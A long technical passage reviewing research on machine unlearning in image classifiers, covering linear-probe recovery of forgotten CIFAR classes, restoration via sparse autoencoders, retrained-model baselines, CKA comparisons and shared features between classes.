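When the methods could change every layer, the features changed, but often very little. Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and took each of the ten classes in turn as the one to forget. They ran each method for three passes through the data, then trained a linear probe on the network's feature vectors, using all the training images with their original labels. The probe chooses among ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

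| Network | Its own forget accuracy (%) | Probe's forget accuracy (%) | Nearest class mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.99 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 52.00 |
| Random labelling | 0.00 | 92.49 | 80.25 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.70 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 55.30 |

All figures are measured on test images and averaged over the ten classes. The last column comes from a simpler classifier, which computes the mean feature vector of each class and assigns each new image to the class whose mean is nearest.

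Random labelling and SalUn lowered the probe's accuracy by only about 1.5 points, which is less than it normally varies between classes. After either method, a new head would recognise the forgotten class almost as well as the original network did. NegGrad+ and SCRUB changed the features more and lowered the probe's accuracy by about 27 and 19 points, but the probe still identified at least two thirds of the forgotten images correctly. Some of that accuracy may not come from the forgotten training data, since networks that never trained on a class can also score well above chance on this test.

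In one run, Gao and colleagues tracked the probe's accuracy while using random labelling to remove the airplane class. The network's accuracy on airplanes fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout. Once the network no longer outputs "airplane", the objective does little to change the features further.

The gap between outputs and features also appears with other datasets and networks. When the same four methods removed one class from CIFAR-100, the probe's accuracy on that class was between 67.20% and 79.00%, compared with 75.00% for the original network. In a vision transformer pretrained on a large photo collection, random labelling left probe accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class at about 98%, much the same as before. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also found that several methods reached 0% forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 but left the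 class easy for a linear probe to recover. At larger scale, *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) found that leading methods either ruined the network's features altogether or modified only the classifier.

An attacker could recover a forgotten class with far fewer labels than the 5,000 airplanes used to train the probe. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) used five. After SalUn had removed a CIFAR-10 class, they averaged the feature vectors of five labelled examples and checked whether new images of the class fell near that average. This recognised 93.2% of the new images. *DECAF* (2026) reports that the feature vectors of misclassified forgotten images often stay tightly clustered, so an attacker might be able to find the clusters without labels and work out what they contain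 afterwards.

### Restoring the class from inside the network

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unlearned network could be made to name the class again without retraining. They kept the network's own head, which a probe would replace, and changed the numbers in the middle of the network.

Jang and colleagues used a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large photo collection, and then on CIFAR-10. The class to forget was "bird". To find the numbers that represented birds, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites a layer's output as a longer list with only a few nonzero entries. These entries are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. They chose the 20 entries that best predicted whether a picture showed a bird. Setting those entries to zero in the original network cut its accuracy on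 birds by 95 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than a quarter of a point.

They then gave the same picture to the original network and the unlearned one, and changed each of the 20 entries in the unlearned network as follows:

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If an entry is 3 in the original network and 1 in the unlearned network, it becomes 1 + 10 × (3 − 1) = 21. The unlearned network's remaining layers then process the altered numbers and give an answer. Jang and colleagues call the unlearning "suppression" if the network starts to answer "bird" again, and "deletion" if it doesn't.

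Twelve unlearning methods were tested by altering layers 8, 9 and 10, one at a time. For eight of them, altering at least one of these layers raised accuracy on birds above 80%. Random labelling and SCRUB reached 100% with each of the three layers, and SalUn reached 96.30% with layer 10. The other four recovered less. One that dampens important weights reached at most 48.30%, and EU-K, which resets some of the layers and retrains them, stayed at 0%.

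The numbers that restore the class come from the original network, which weakens the result. For every bird picture, the test gives the unlearned network the original network's evidence that the picture shows a bird, with the difference multiplied by ten. If the unlearned network then answers "bird", its later layers must still convert that evidence into the right answer, but its earlier layers might no longer produce the evidence on their own. One of the eight restored networks had never trained on CIFAR-10's birds, and Jang and colleagues attribute its result to what it had learned from ImageNet-21K.

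The test can also miss a fully intact class. A bias shift leaves the two networks with identical features, so the difference in the formula is zero and the procedure adds nothing. The network would still never answer "bird", and the test would indicate deletion even though a probe could recover the class completely. EU-K's 0% could have the same explanation if it resets only layers after the ones the researchers altered.

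Jang and colleagues caution that the entries a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its settings, and that other researchers have extracted apparently meaningful entries from networks with random weights.

Despite these problems, the experiment adds to the probe results by showing that a method can suppress a class before the features reach the head. Altering the entries can only have an effect where the two networks differ, so random labelling must have changed the transformer's earlier layers, and perhaps its head too. The head could still output "bird" when the bird features were strong enough.

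### Which layers unlearning changes

Habbati and colleagues measured gradients to find where in a network unlearning acts. Before any unlearning, they computed the gradient of the loss on the forget set, which has one entry per weight, then squared the entries and summed them within each layer. These sums show how the squared gradient's total, sometimes called the gradient's energy, is divided across the network. In ResNet-18, which has four main blocks of layers, the last two blocks and the head accounted for about 92% of the total on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100.

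Unlearning can alter the class's representation a great deal even if it mostly changes the end of the network, because the last block computes the feature vector. The last two blocks and the head also contain about 94% of ResNet-18's weights, so 92% is roughly what an even spread would give. The gradient on the retain set had about 95% of its total in the same layers, so the pattern is not specific to forgetting.

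Habbati and colleagues use the measurement mainly to explain why SalUn's choice of weights makes so little difference. They compared SalUn with two variants, one that changed an equally large random selection of weights and one that changed all of them. The five-example test recovered 93.2% of the forgotten class after SalUn, 93.9% after the random selection and 93.6% when all weights were changed. With a linear probe, the differences were at most 0.2 points. The weights SalUn selects for one class also overlap about as much with its selection for another class as with a selection based on the retain set, so SalUn is apparently not finding weights specific to airplanes.

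To test whether forgetting depends on the later layers, they froze the last block and the head, which left only a quarter of the weights free to change. Random labelling still lowered forget accuracy to between 0% and 4%. The probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was 96.8%, compared with 98.0% after SalUn. (Their probe gave higher figures than Gao and colleagues' did throughout.)

This experiment rules out the head as a complete explanation. With the head frozen, the early layers had to move the airplane features to where the old head would classify them differently. The airplanes still formed a group there, and a new head could identify them. Habbati and colleagues conclude that changing which weights are updated won't erase a class, and that the objective has to change. Their experiments cover only ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets, but the reasoning applies to any objective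 that depends only on the network's outputs.

### When only the answers matter

Output-level forgetting is enough for a company whose users see only the network's answers. For example, a photo-sorting service that keeps its network on its own computers can use the bias edit and reverse it later. Removing airplanes from the features could damage the representation of birds and ships without benefiting the users.

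*Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) explains when this reasoning holds. If the head produces the same scores from two networks' different features, the difference is harmless as long as the head stays fixed. The company's choice is therefore reasonable if users can't see the features, nobody outside the company can train the network, and the company doesn't plan to adapt it to another task.

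The service also has to return only the winning label. In the three-class example, suppose it hides the airplane score but shows the bird and ship scores. A bird gets 1 and −1/2, a ship gets −1/2 and 1, and an airplane gets −1/2 and −1/2. Users can then identify every airplane by its two equal scores.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found a related leak in real unlearning methods. Many of them lower the probability of the forgotten class without controlling how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. A network retrained without airplanes divides it in its own way, perhaps giving much of it to "bird". The thesis introduces a membership-inference attack that detects unlearned images from the probability of the class most similar to the forgotten one. A single label reveals much less than a full list of probabilities, so a company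 that needs only output-level forgetting has good reason to return as little as possible.

The conditions fail completely if customers can train the head. When someone takes one training step on the head using a single image x₁, the scores for any other image x change by

−η × g × (φ(x₁) · φ(x))

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores for x₁, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The change is large for images whose feature vectors resemble that of x₁. Dolgova and colleagues prove that two networks with identical answers can disagree after one such step if these products differ between them.

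In the three-class example, all airplanes share one feature vector, so a training step on one airplane changes the scores of every airplane equally. With the reversed row, an airplane scores −1 for "airplane" and −1/2 for "bird" and "ship", which gives "airplane" a probability of about 23%. One step on a single labelled airplane, with a learning rate of 0.5, raises its airplane score to about −0.62 and lowers the other two to about −0.69. The network then labels every airplane correctly and still gets the birds and ships right. A learning rate of 0.5 is very large, and a real network would need more steps and more pictures because its feature vectors are scattered. But a customer who can train the head needs only a few labelled pictures with features close to those of the original 5,000 airplanes, not the originals themselves.

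## Networks trained without the class from the start

A customer with labelled airplane pictures could also add the class to a network that had never trained on airplanes. Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving out a different class each time. These retrained models never predicted the missing class, so their forget accuracy was 0%. But a linear probe on their feature vectors recognised 77.35% of the test images from that class, compared with 94.02% for networks trained on all ten.

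On CIFAR-100, the probe recognised an average of 85.20% of the class's test images in networks that had never trained on the class, compared with 75.00% in the original network. These averages cover only five classes with 100 test images each, and the scores varied a lot between classes, so chance may explain part of the difference.

### Recognising airplanes by the features of birds and ships

The probe learns what an airplane looks like from the labelled pictures that the researcher supplies. The network only has to compute features that set airplanes apart, and features learned for other classes can do that. Imagine a network trained on birds, ships and trucks, with just three entries in its feature vector:

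| Picture | Wings | Sky behind | Metal surface | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ship | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Airplane | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each feature helps tell birds, ships and trucks apart, so training encourages the network to learn it. A new row in the head with weights (1, 1, 1) and a bias of −2.5 gives airplanes a positive score and everything else a negative score. Real features are seldom this easy to name, but a network with 512 of them can combine them in many more ways.

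Gao and colleagues attribute their result to this reuse, which researchers call transferability and usually consider a strength of deep networks. If they are right, the probe should do worse when related classes are missing too, and it does. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five. With two whole superclasses left out, the probe correctly classified 60.94% of the images from the ten missing classes, compared with 75.90% for the original network. With 20 of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes left out, the figures were 30.36% and 66.08%. Part of the drop may occur because the probe must also tell the missing classes from one another.

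Pretraining has the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on nine CIFAR-10 classes. The probe correctly classified 97.71% of images from the tenth class, almost the same as the 98.17% after fine-tuning on all ten. ImageNet also contains photographs of aircraft, dogs and trucks, so "retrained" here means only that the network was not fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 images of the missing class.

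### Why another probe found only 45%

*Erased, but Not Gone* reports a much lower figure for a ResNet-18 retrained without the CIFAR-10 airplanes. Its probe recognised 45.14% of them, compared with 98.20% for the original network, and the paper concludes that retraining no longer keeps the class linearly separable. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Gao and colleagues | *Erased, but Not Gone* |
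|---|---|---|
| Missing class | Each of the ten in turn | Airplane only |
| Images used for scoring | Test images | Apparently the training images |
| Network's starting weights | Random | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 |
| Probe training | Settings not given | Ten passes, learning rate 0.001 |
| Probe accuracy, missing class (%) | 77.35 | 45.14 |
| Probe accuracy, other classes (%) | 90.49 | 98.26 |

The choice of class can't explain a gap of 32 points. The ten scores that Gao and colleagues averaged had a standard deviation of 4.55 points, so none of them can be more than about 14 points from the average. Their probe must therefore have recognised at least 63% of airplanes.

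The choice of images and starting weights should have raised the score in *Erased, but Not Gone*. A probe usually does better on the images it was trained on than on new ones, and pretraining on a hundred other classes should give the network more features to combine.

That leaves the training of the probe, which is probably the main cause. In a retrained network, the nine familiar classes already form tight clusters, so a new head learns them quickly. The airplanes are more scattered, and a head trained for only ten passes at a low learning rate may not have finished learning them. The scores on the other nine classes fit this explanation. The probe in *Erased, but Not Gone* kept almost all of its correct answers on them, while Gao and colleagues' probe lost several points, perhaps because it labelled more doubtful images as the missing class. Running both probes on the same network would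 show whether their training explains the difference.

### Subtracting the retrained score

Since a network that never saw the class can score 77%, a high probe score after unlearning doesn't by itself show that anything remains from the deleted images. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, therefore subtract the retrained model's score and call the difference the forgetting gap:

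forgetting gap = probe accuracy after unlearning − probe accuracy after retraining

In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different parts of the same data. In one study of this arrangement, two parties each held part of every image and sent feature vectors to a third party, which held the labels. The third party can therefore see features it did not compute, so hiding the final answer does not protect the information in them.

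The probe had only to separate the forgotten class from everything else, so guessing scores about 50%, and its results are not comparable with those of a ten-way probe. On CIFAR-10, it scored 82.8% on the retrained model and 86.8% after boundary unlearning, a method that shifts the network's decision boundaries. Because the retrained model never trained on the class, most of the 86.8% is not evidence that unlearning failed. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, the same method left a gap of 15.4 points between the retrained and unlearned models, with a forget accuracy of zero. On handwritten digits, the probe scored above 97% on every unlearned network and the gaps were below 1.5 points, so a network that has never trained on a digit evidently computes nearly everything needed to recognise it.

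The subtraction also changes how Gao and colleagues' results look. The following table gives the probe accuracy on one forgotten class, in points above or below the retrained model:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +16.7 | −10.2 | +14.4 |
| NegGrad+ | −10.3 | −18.0 | +11.6 |
| Random labelling | +15.1 | −6.2 | +11.6 |
| SalUn | +15.2 | −7.4 | +9.2 |
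| SCRUB | −2.6 | −12.8 | +9.6 |

On CIFAR-10, random labelling and SalUn left much more of the class in the features than retraining without the class did, while NegGrad+ and SCRUB left less. On CIFAR-100, every method scored below the retrained baseline, but so did the original network, which had forgotten nothing. A score below the baseline is therefore evidence of forgetting only if the original network scores clearly above it.

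A negative gap can also mean that the method has ruined the network's accuracy on the other classes. Yu and colleagues measured a gap of −13.3 points on CIFAR-10 for UNSIR, which damages the class with specially made noise and then tries to repair the rest. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 23.3%, down from nearly 90%. Extending boundary unlearning to 20 passes shrank the gap on CIFAR-10 to 0.6 points, but accuracy on the other classes fell to 21.8%.

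Probing cannot show whether a network has forgotten an arbitrary set of images, such as a hundred pictures that a photographer wants deleted. When Yu and colleagues deleted a random 5% or 10% of the training images, a probe could not separate the deleted images from the rest in any network, including the retrained one. Its scores stayed around 50%, because belonging to an arbitrary set leaves no visible pattern in the features.

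### Comparing how networks arrange the same pictures

A probe checks one property of the features, so a network could match the retrained model's probe score and differ from it in many other ways. *Erased, but Not Gone* compares the representations more broadly with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Two networks trained from different starting points may use their 512 entries for different things, so comparing entry 1 with entry 1 is pointless. CKA instead compares which pictures each network treats as similar:

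CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

X has one row for each picture, holding the first network's feature vector minus the average over all the pictures. Y holds the same for the second network. XXᵀ is a table of the dot products between every pair of rows in X, and YYᵀ is the same for Y. The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds the products, and each ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It is 1 when one table is a constant multiple of the other and 0 when no feature of one network is correlated with any feature of the other across the pictures.

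Suppose there are four pictures and each feature vector is a single number. One network gives 1, 1, −1, −1 and another gives 2, 0, −1, −1. The numerator is (2 + 0 + 1 + 1)² = 16 and the norms are 4 and 6, so CKA is 16/(4 × 6), or about 0.67. Doubling all of one network's numbers or reversing their signs would not change CKA.

Retrained models also differ among themselves, so the researchers trained ten with different random seeds and used the similarity between pairs to set a normal range. For the airplane images, it ran from 0.777 to 0.836. They then compared other networks with these ten:

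| Network | CKA on airplanes | CKA on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Another retrained model | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 |

Because the range came from only ten retrained models, the researchers resampled them 10,000 times and recalculated the range each time. They counted a network as inconsistent with retraining if it fell outside the range in at least 95% of the samples. They repeated the procedure for five more measures, such as whether unlearning moved the average feature vector in the same direction as retraining did. The extra retrained model was never inconsistent, though one of its six results was inconclusive. Six of the seven unlearning methods failed all six tests, and the other failed four and had two inconclusive results. Passing would not have proved successful forgetting, because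 networks can differ in ways that none of the six measures detects.

SCRUB ended up less similar to the retrained models than the original network was, even though its probe score of 46.02% nearly matched their 45.14%. The CKA figure for airplanes compares how the networks arrange airplanes relative to one another, because it uses only airplane pictures and subtracts their average, which removes the position of the whole group. The probe tests whether airplanes are separate from birds and ships, so the two results are compatible. A low CKA shows that the method has not reproduced retraining, but it doesn't show that anyone can still recognise the class.

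The comparison also works only if retrained models resemble one another. Dolgova and colleagues found that they did for a small vision transformer but not for ResNet-56, a deeper relative of ResNet-18. Independently retrained ResNet-56 models had much lower CKA with one another. A model produced by the unlearning method AMUN was as similar to the chosen reference as another retrained model was, or slightly more similar.

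### Equal answers that come apart

An unlearned network can also match the retrained model's scores exactly on every training image and still have different features. *Erased, but Not Gone* proves this by taking the retrained model and adding a fixed nonzero vector z₀ to the feature vector of every airplane, where Wz₀ = 0. W has ten rows and the feature vector has 512 entries, so at least 502 independent directions satisfy this condition. The head produces the same scores, but the added z₀ distinguishes airplanes from other images in the features.

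Such a hidden difference can surface as soon as someone trains the head, as Dolgova and colleagues proved. Take one output score and two pictures, an airplane and a bird, in these two networks:

| | Airplane features | Bird features | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Unlearned | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

Both networks give both pictures a score of 1, because the head ignores the second entry. One training step on the airplane then adds 0.1 times its feature vector to each head. The retrained model's head becomes (1.1, 0), which gives both pictures a score of 1.1. The unlearned network's head becomes (1.1, 0.1), which gives the airplane 1.2 and the bird 1.0, because the network's features already distinguished the two pictures before the step.

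The general proof applies the earlier formula for a training step on the head to both networks. Equal scores give them the same gradient g_i for picture x_i, so after a step on that picture their scores for another picture x_j differ by

−η g_i [φ_R(x_i) · φ_R(x_j) − φ_U(x_i) · φ_U(x_j)]

where R is the retrained model and U the unlearned one. Square this difference, divide by η²‖g_i‖², and add up the results over all pairs of pictures. The total is

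‖Φ_RΦ_Rᵀ − Φ_UΦ_Uᵀ‖²

where each Φ has one row per picture, holding its feature vector. These are the same tables of dot products that CKA compares, before subtracting the averages. Subtracting the averages can only make the difference smaller, so any mismatch in the centred tables sets a minimum for the total disagreement after these updates. For the two networks to stay in agreement whichever picture comes next, the tables must be identical.

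### A deletion that requires a new feature

Dolgova and colleagues construct a case where deleting a tiny part of the training data causes the retrained network to learn a feature that the original never had. A retrained network's features are therefore not always a subset of the original's, although people usually think of forgetting as removal.

Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and three input numbers. The first number is a shortcut because it always equals y times a constant c. The other two have random signs. In the larger of two groups of examples, the product of these signs equals y. In the smaller group, which is the one to delete, it equals −y. This kind of rule is called XOR ("exclusive or") because the label depends on whether the two signs agree, and no weighted sum of the two numbers can express it.

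Let the small group be a fraction ε of the data. The two numbers have size √ε in the large group and √(1−ε) in the small one. If ε is 0.01, their product has size 0.01 in 99% of the examples, where it agrees with the label, and size 0.99 in the remaining 1%, where it disagrees. On average the two cancel:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

A network trained on all the data gets no useful signal from the product, so the product feature has zero strength throughout training and the network learns only the shortcut. After the deletion, the product always agrees with the label. The shortcut still works, but the weights that compute the product grow at a rate proportional to their size, so they eventually outgrow the shortcut's weight. By Theorem 4.1, the shortcut's strength relative to the product feature tends to zero in the retrained model.

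The same paper proves that common unlearning methods handle this case badly. Random labelling, with or without extra training on the retain set, drives the ratio of shortcut to product strength towards (1−ε)/(2ε), which is 49.5 for ε = 0.01, so the network still relies mainly on the shortcut. Gradient ascent on the deleted examples reaches the retrained model's balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining from scratch, with the gap becoming arbitrarily small, in which case there is little reason to use it.

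The example depends on an exact cancellation, and the two numbers are about ten times larger in the deleted group than in the rest. Dolgova and colleagues accept that some real deletions may leave the features essentially unchanged. The deleted group also contains both labels, so this isn't class deletion. But the theorem does show that matching a retrained model can require a network to learn something, even though the goal is to forget.

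### Eight unlearning methods and 102 kinds of flower

To see whether real networks behave this way, Dolgova and colleagues removed one CIFAR-100 class from each of the 20 superclasses, a fifth of the training data. They used a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so they withheld the deleted images from the retrained models only during fine-tuning. They trained 20 networks for each condition and looked for features that recurred across runs. A feature here is a pattern of responses across a set of images, found by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which feature vectors vary most.

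For each feature t of the retrained models, they measured its strength w_t and a penalty d_t, which is 0 if the unlearned networks contain a close match and 1 if they contain nothing similar. The share of the retrained features that is missing is then

D = √(Σ (w_t d_t)²) / √(Σ w_t²)

Swapping the two sets of networks measures the opposite problem, which is that the unlearned networks have features the retrained ones lack. Between the original and retrained networks, the two measures were about equal, so the retrained networks had lost some features and gained others.

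They then froze each network and trained a new head on Flowers-102, a collection of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. D in this table is measured on the flower pictures:

| Network | Missing features, D | Accuracy on flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69 |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.61 |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.49 |
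| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44 |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00 |
| Random labelling | 0.160 | 75.46 |

Retraining did not reduce accuracy on the new task, while random labelling reduced it by nearly 15 points. The methods with more missing features generally did worse, with NegGrad+ as the main exception. But influence unlearning, the best of the eight, still had 100% forget accuracy, so it had not forgotten anything. Fine-tuning only continues training on the retain set, yet it lost more than ten points, so some of the loss probably comes from the extra training and not from forgetting.

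Representation unlearning shows that a method can nearly match retraining on the usual accuracy scores and still produce different features. Its accuracies were the closest to the retrained model's, at 100.0% on the retain set (against 100.0%), 2.8% on the forget set (against 0.0%) and 70.6% on the test set (against 70.8%). But its features on the deleted images were the furthest from those of the retrained models. When the researchers trained a new head on the retain set and half of the deleted images, representation unlearning also deviated from retraining more than most of the other methods did.

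Dolgova and colleagues tested whether the missing features caused the poor results by copying them from the retrained model into the SalUn network. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a second dataset of cats and dogs, while adding random features did not. The random features were a fairly weak control, because they were combinations of what the SalUn network already computed and so gave the new head no new information. A stronger control would have copied other features from the retrained model. The experiment still shows that the retrained model's features contain something useful that SalUn had lost.

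### Is retraining the right reference?

Retraining guarantees that the deleted examples have no influence on the network, if they weren't used in earlier pretraining, but it doesn't guarantee that the concept is absent. Gao and colleagues' retrained models fully meet the instance-level definition of forgetting but fail the concept-level one, even though nothing went wrong in the procedure.

People who defend retraining as the reference can argue that it gives those who request deletion what they asked for. Someone who withdraws 5,000 airplane pictures has no claim on what the network learned from birds. A probe score also means little without a retrained baseline, as the 77% and 45% figures show, and the baseline guards against mistaking a ruined network for one that has forgotten the class. *Erased, but Not Gone* uses retraining only to expose failures that output tests miss, "not as a universal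 axiom". Dolgova and colleagues add that a retrained model keeps features that are useful for other tasks, which a company will want if it plans to adapt the network.

The case against using retraining as the standard is strongest when an operator wants the network to lose the ability to recognise a category. A method that reduced the probe's accuracy on airplanes to 10% and kept the other classes intact would be a complete success for this operator, but it would count as a deviation in every comparison with retraining. Gao and colleagues side with the operator and treat the retrained model as a baseline that a better method could beat, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy on the other classes.

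Retraining networks for comparison is also expensive. Checking one unlearned network in the manner of *Erased, but Not Gone* takes ten full retrainings, and a company that can afford those could use one of the retrained networks instead. The comparison is also unstable, because how much of the class survives depends on the other training data. If CIFAR-10's airplanes are left out, a network trained from random weights and one pretrained on ImageNet both count as retrained, but the second can leave airplanes almost as easy to recognise as if they had been included.

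## Features shared between classes: forgetting "dinosaur" and keeping "wolf"

Classes share features, which is why a linear probe could pick out airplanes in a network trained only on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. Sharing also makes it hard to remove one class without harming another. In CIFAR-100, for example, pictures of dinosaurs and wolves may both show four legs, a tail and open jaws. Destroying every feature the network uses to recognise dinosaurs will probably make it worse at recognising wolves, but keeping the features it uses for wolves may leave enough for someone to recognise dinosaurs.

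### From edges to whole animals

How much two classes share depends on the layer. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-18, each number in an early layer comes from a small patch of the image, often 3 by 3 pixels. The next layer combines 3 by 3 patches of those numbers, so each of its numbers covers 5 by 5 pixels. Numbers in early layers can therefore respond to an edge or a texture, but only those in later layers cover enough of the image to respond to a head or a whole animal.

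Zeiler and Fergus saw this progression in a network trained on ImageNet (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2014). They found the images that most strongly activated a given part of a layer, then traced the activation back to the pixels that caused it. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in various poses.

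Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested whether the early layers are general in *How Transferable Are Features in Deep Neural Networks?*. They split ImageNet's classes into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. They then copied and froze its first few layers and trained the remaining layers on the other half. Copying one or two layers barely reduced accuracy, copying three reduced it slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it more. Part of the drop came from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other, which reduced accuracy even when the classes stayed the same.

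*Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) offers a theory of why training produces such a hierarchy. It proves that, for a simplified family of deep networks, gradient training can learn complicated functions efficiently by building them from simpler ones. In this theory, training the later layers also corrects errors in the earlier ones. If real networks behave similarly, an unlearning method that changes which features the last layers use can also alter the earlier layers.

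Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, measured the sharing layer by layer. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and chose its five tree classes as the ones to forget. At each layer, they found 16 directions that capture most of the variation among the retained images, and another set of directions for the trees. For a tree direction q of length 1, the overlap is

‖P_R q‖

where P_R projects q onto the space that the 16 retained directions span. The overlap is 1 if q lies entirely inside that space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. On average it was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the first two of the network's four blocks, and between 0.4 and 0.6 in the last.

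Some of this decline comes from layer size. In a layer with d inputs, a random direction has an expected squared overlap of 16/d, so the overlap is about 0.25 when d is 256 and about 0.09 when d is 2,048. The measured values are far above these random values, so even the last block had not fully separated the trees from everything else.

Two further results, both from Tang and colleagues, suggest that the overlap matters in practice. They make a network forget a class by subtracting part of each layer's weights. When they left the first 35 or 40 convolutional layers unchanged, forget accuracy fell just as far, and accuracy on the retained classes and on test images was 2 to 5 points higher. In one version of their method, removing the term that protects shared directions lowered retain accuracy from about 99% to between 71% and 94%.

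Removing all five tree classes at once was probably an easy case, because no other tree remained to share their features. A network that must forget "dinosaur" still has to recognise crocodiles, lizards, snakes and turtles, which CIFAR-100 puts in the same superclass.

### Two sets of features and what they have in common

MeGU, the method that Wang and colleagues tested on randomly chosen pictures as well as on whole classes, starts from a hypothesis about these levels. They suppose that training gives the network a set of feature patterns for each class k, and a map from that set to the concept of the class:

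P_k = {p_k1, …, p_kM} and P_k ↦ C_k

For two classes i and j, the shared features are the intersection P_i ∩ P_j. The features unique to class i are what remains of P_i after removing the shared ones. Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a dinosaur and a wolf. Suppose the sets are

P_dinosaur = {legs, tail, jaws, scales, long neck}

P_wolf = {legs, tail, jaws, fur, pointed ears}

The dinosaur and the wolf share legs, a tail and jaws, while scales and a long neck are unique to the dinosaur. Deleting all of P_dinosaur would remove three of the wolf's five features. The wolf would stay intact if only the unique features were deleted, but the network would then detect just legs, a tail and jaws in a picture of a dinosaur, which fits "wolf" better than most other classes.

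The definition compares only two classes at a time, and adding a third can change which features count as unique. In CIFAR-100, crocodiles also have scales and camels also have long necks, so with those classes in the retain set, no feature in P_dinosaur is unique to dinosaurs. Likewise, only the combination of wings, metal surface and sky identified the airplane. In such cases, a method can't safely delete any of the features and can only change how the network combines them. The map from features to concept is therefore important, but anyone with access to the features can learn the combination again.

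Wang and colleagues take the idea of a map from *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concepts Inference and Data Poisoning* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which describes features as mapped onto a higher-dimensional space of concepts. The two papers use "concept" differently. For Chang and colleagues, a concept is a meaning, such as "antlers", that people can recognise in a group of features. A class such as "deer" has several of these concepts, whereas each class in MeGU has exactly one.

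The earlier method also begins by identifying which concepts matter, using a second model trained to describe each picture by the concepts it contains and predict the class from that description. For deer, antlers mattered most. Chang and colleagues also found that the original model confused antlers with propellers, so they masked the deer's main features with material from airplane pictures and continued training on the altered pictures. They chose this approach because of the same trade-off. When several classes share a feature, cutting its link to one class may make the model forget too little, while deleting it from all of them makes the model forget too much.

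Some operators want a model to forget the shared feature itself. *Don't Forget Too Much* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers an operator who wants a face-recognition model to stop using skin colour, which appears in every picture of every class. The paper defines success as a model that behaves as if none of its training data had contained that feature. This request requires the damage to other classes' features that MeGU is designed to avoid.

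### Forgetting with noise: UNSIR

MeGU builds on UNSIR (unlearning by selective impair and repair), a method from *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021). UNSIR is designed for a company that is no longer allowed to look at the data it has to forget. The paper's example is a face-recognition company that has already deleted a customer's photographs and has only the trained network and some of the retained images.

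UNSIR first makes an artificial image that the network finds as unlike the forgotten class as possible. It starts from random pixels N, keeps the network's weights fixed, and adjusts the pixels to minimise

−L(f(N), dinosaur) + λ‖N‖

L is the loss for the label "dinosaur", which is high when the network gives that label a low probability. The minus sign makes the search favour a high loss. The second term keeps the pixel values small, because otherwise the network might learn to associate large pixel values with the class.

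In the impair step, UNSIR trains the network for one pass at a high learning rate on a mixture of retained images and this noise, with the noise labelled "dinosaur". A small example shows why this damages the class. Suppose the dinosaur row of the head is (2, −1) and a picture of a dinosaur has the feature vector (2, −1), so it scores 5. Noise with the feature vector (−2, 1) scores −5. Training the network to call the noise a dinosaur moves the row towards the noise, for example by half its feature vector:

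(2, −1) + 0.5 × (−2, 1) = (1, −0.5)

The real dinosaur now scores 2.5, half as much as before. In an actual network, the same training also changes the earlier layers, which the network uses to recognize wolves and lizards. The repair step therefore trains the network for another pass on retained images only. Yu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that this doesn't always succeed.

Wang and colleagues object that UNSIR's noise works against every feature of the forgotten class, including those shared with other classes. They also object that UNSIR works only on features, so the map from those features to the concept may persist, leaving the forgetting incomplete.

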